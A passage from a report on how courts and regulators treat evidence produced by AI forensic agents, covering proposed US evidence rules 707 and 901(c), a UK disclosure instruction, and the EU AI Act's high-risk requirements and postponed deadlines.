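A reasoning trace alone would probably not satisfy the draft. The expert would have to explain why the system's output is reliable, and the trace is part of that output. An action log would be more useful, because the note directs courts to consider what records a system keeps and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. Reproducing the output could become impossible if the model runs on a company's servers and the company withdraws that version before trial.

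The note also recognises that a lawyer can't cross-examine an AI system, and suggests that the opposing side might point out inconsistencies in the system's earlier output. This could be easy with an agent, because a lawyer could run it ten times on the same disk and show the jury any conclusions that differed.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May, the committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment until it had consulted technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission by the advocacy group LCJ. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing"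 the project.

The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, 901(c), to hold in reserve. A party who calls an item fabricated would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. If a court accepted a forensic agent's "forged" verdict as that initial evidence, a false positive would make a genuine photograph harder to use in court. This is a real concern because GPT-4.1 called many genuine photographs fake when it had tools.

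A UK judge has instructed expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). Such disclosure alerts the other side to something they can question, but it does not explain or validate the AI's output.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and leaves national courts to decide what evidence to admit. Annex III of the text adopted in 2024 lists the uses that the Act treats as high-risk. They include the use of AI by or on behalf of police and other law enforcement bodies to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations and prosecutions. An agent that tells the police whether a photograph is authentic would probably count as high-risk. An agent that only searches a laptop for records might not, because the Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks. The company's private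 investigation in Berlin would fall outside this high-risk use.

The Act requires both explanation and validation for high-risk systems. Developers must make a system's output clear enough for users to interpret, build in automatic logging, and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. They must also design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. A person seriously affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The system's user could give this explanation without knowing how the model reached its output.

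These requirements do not yet apply to AI that evaluates evidence. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). DLA Piper, another law firm, gives the same date for systems used in law enforcement and the administration of justice.

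The validation requirement is also weaker than the black-box studies used to test fingerprint examiners. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum error rate. For AI that evaluates evidence, the 2024 text lets developers assess their own compliance, without an outside body testing the system first.
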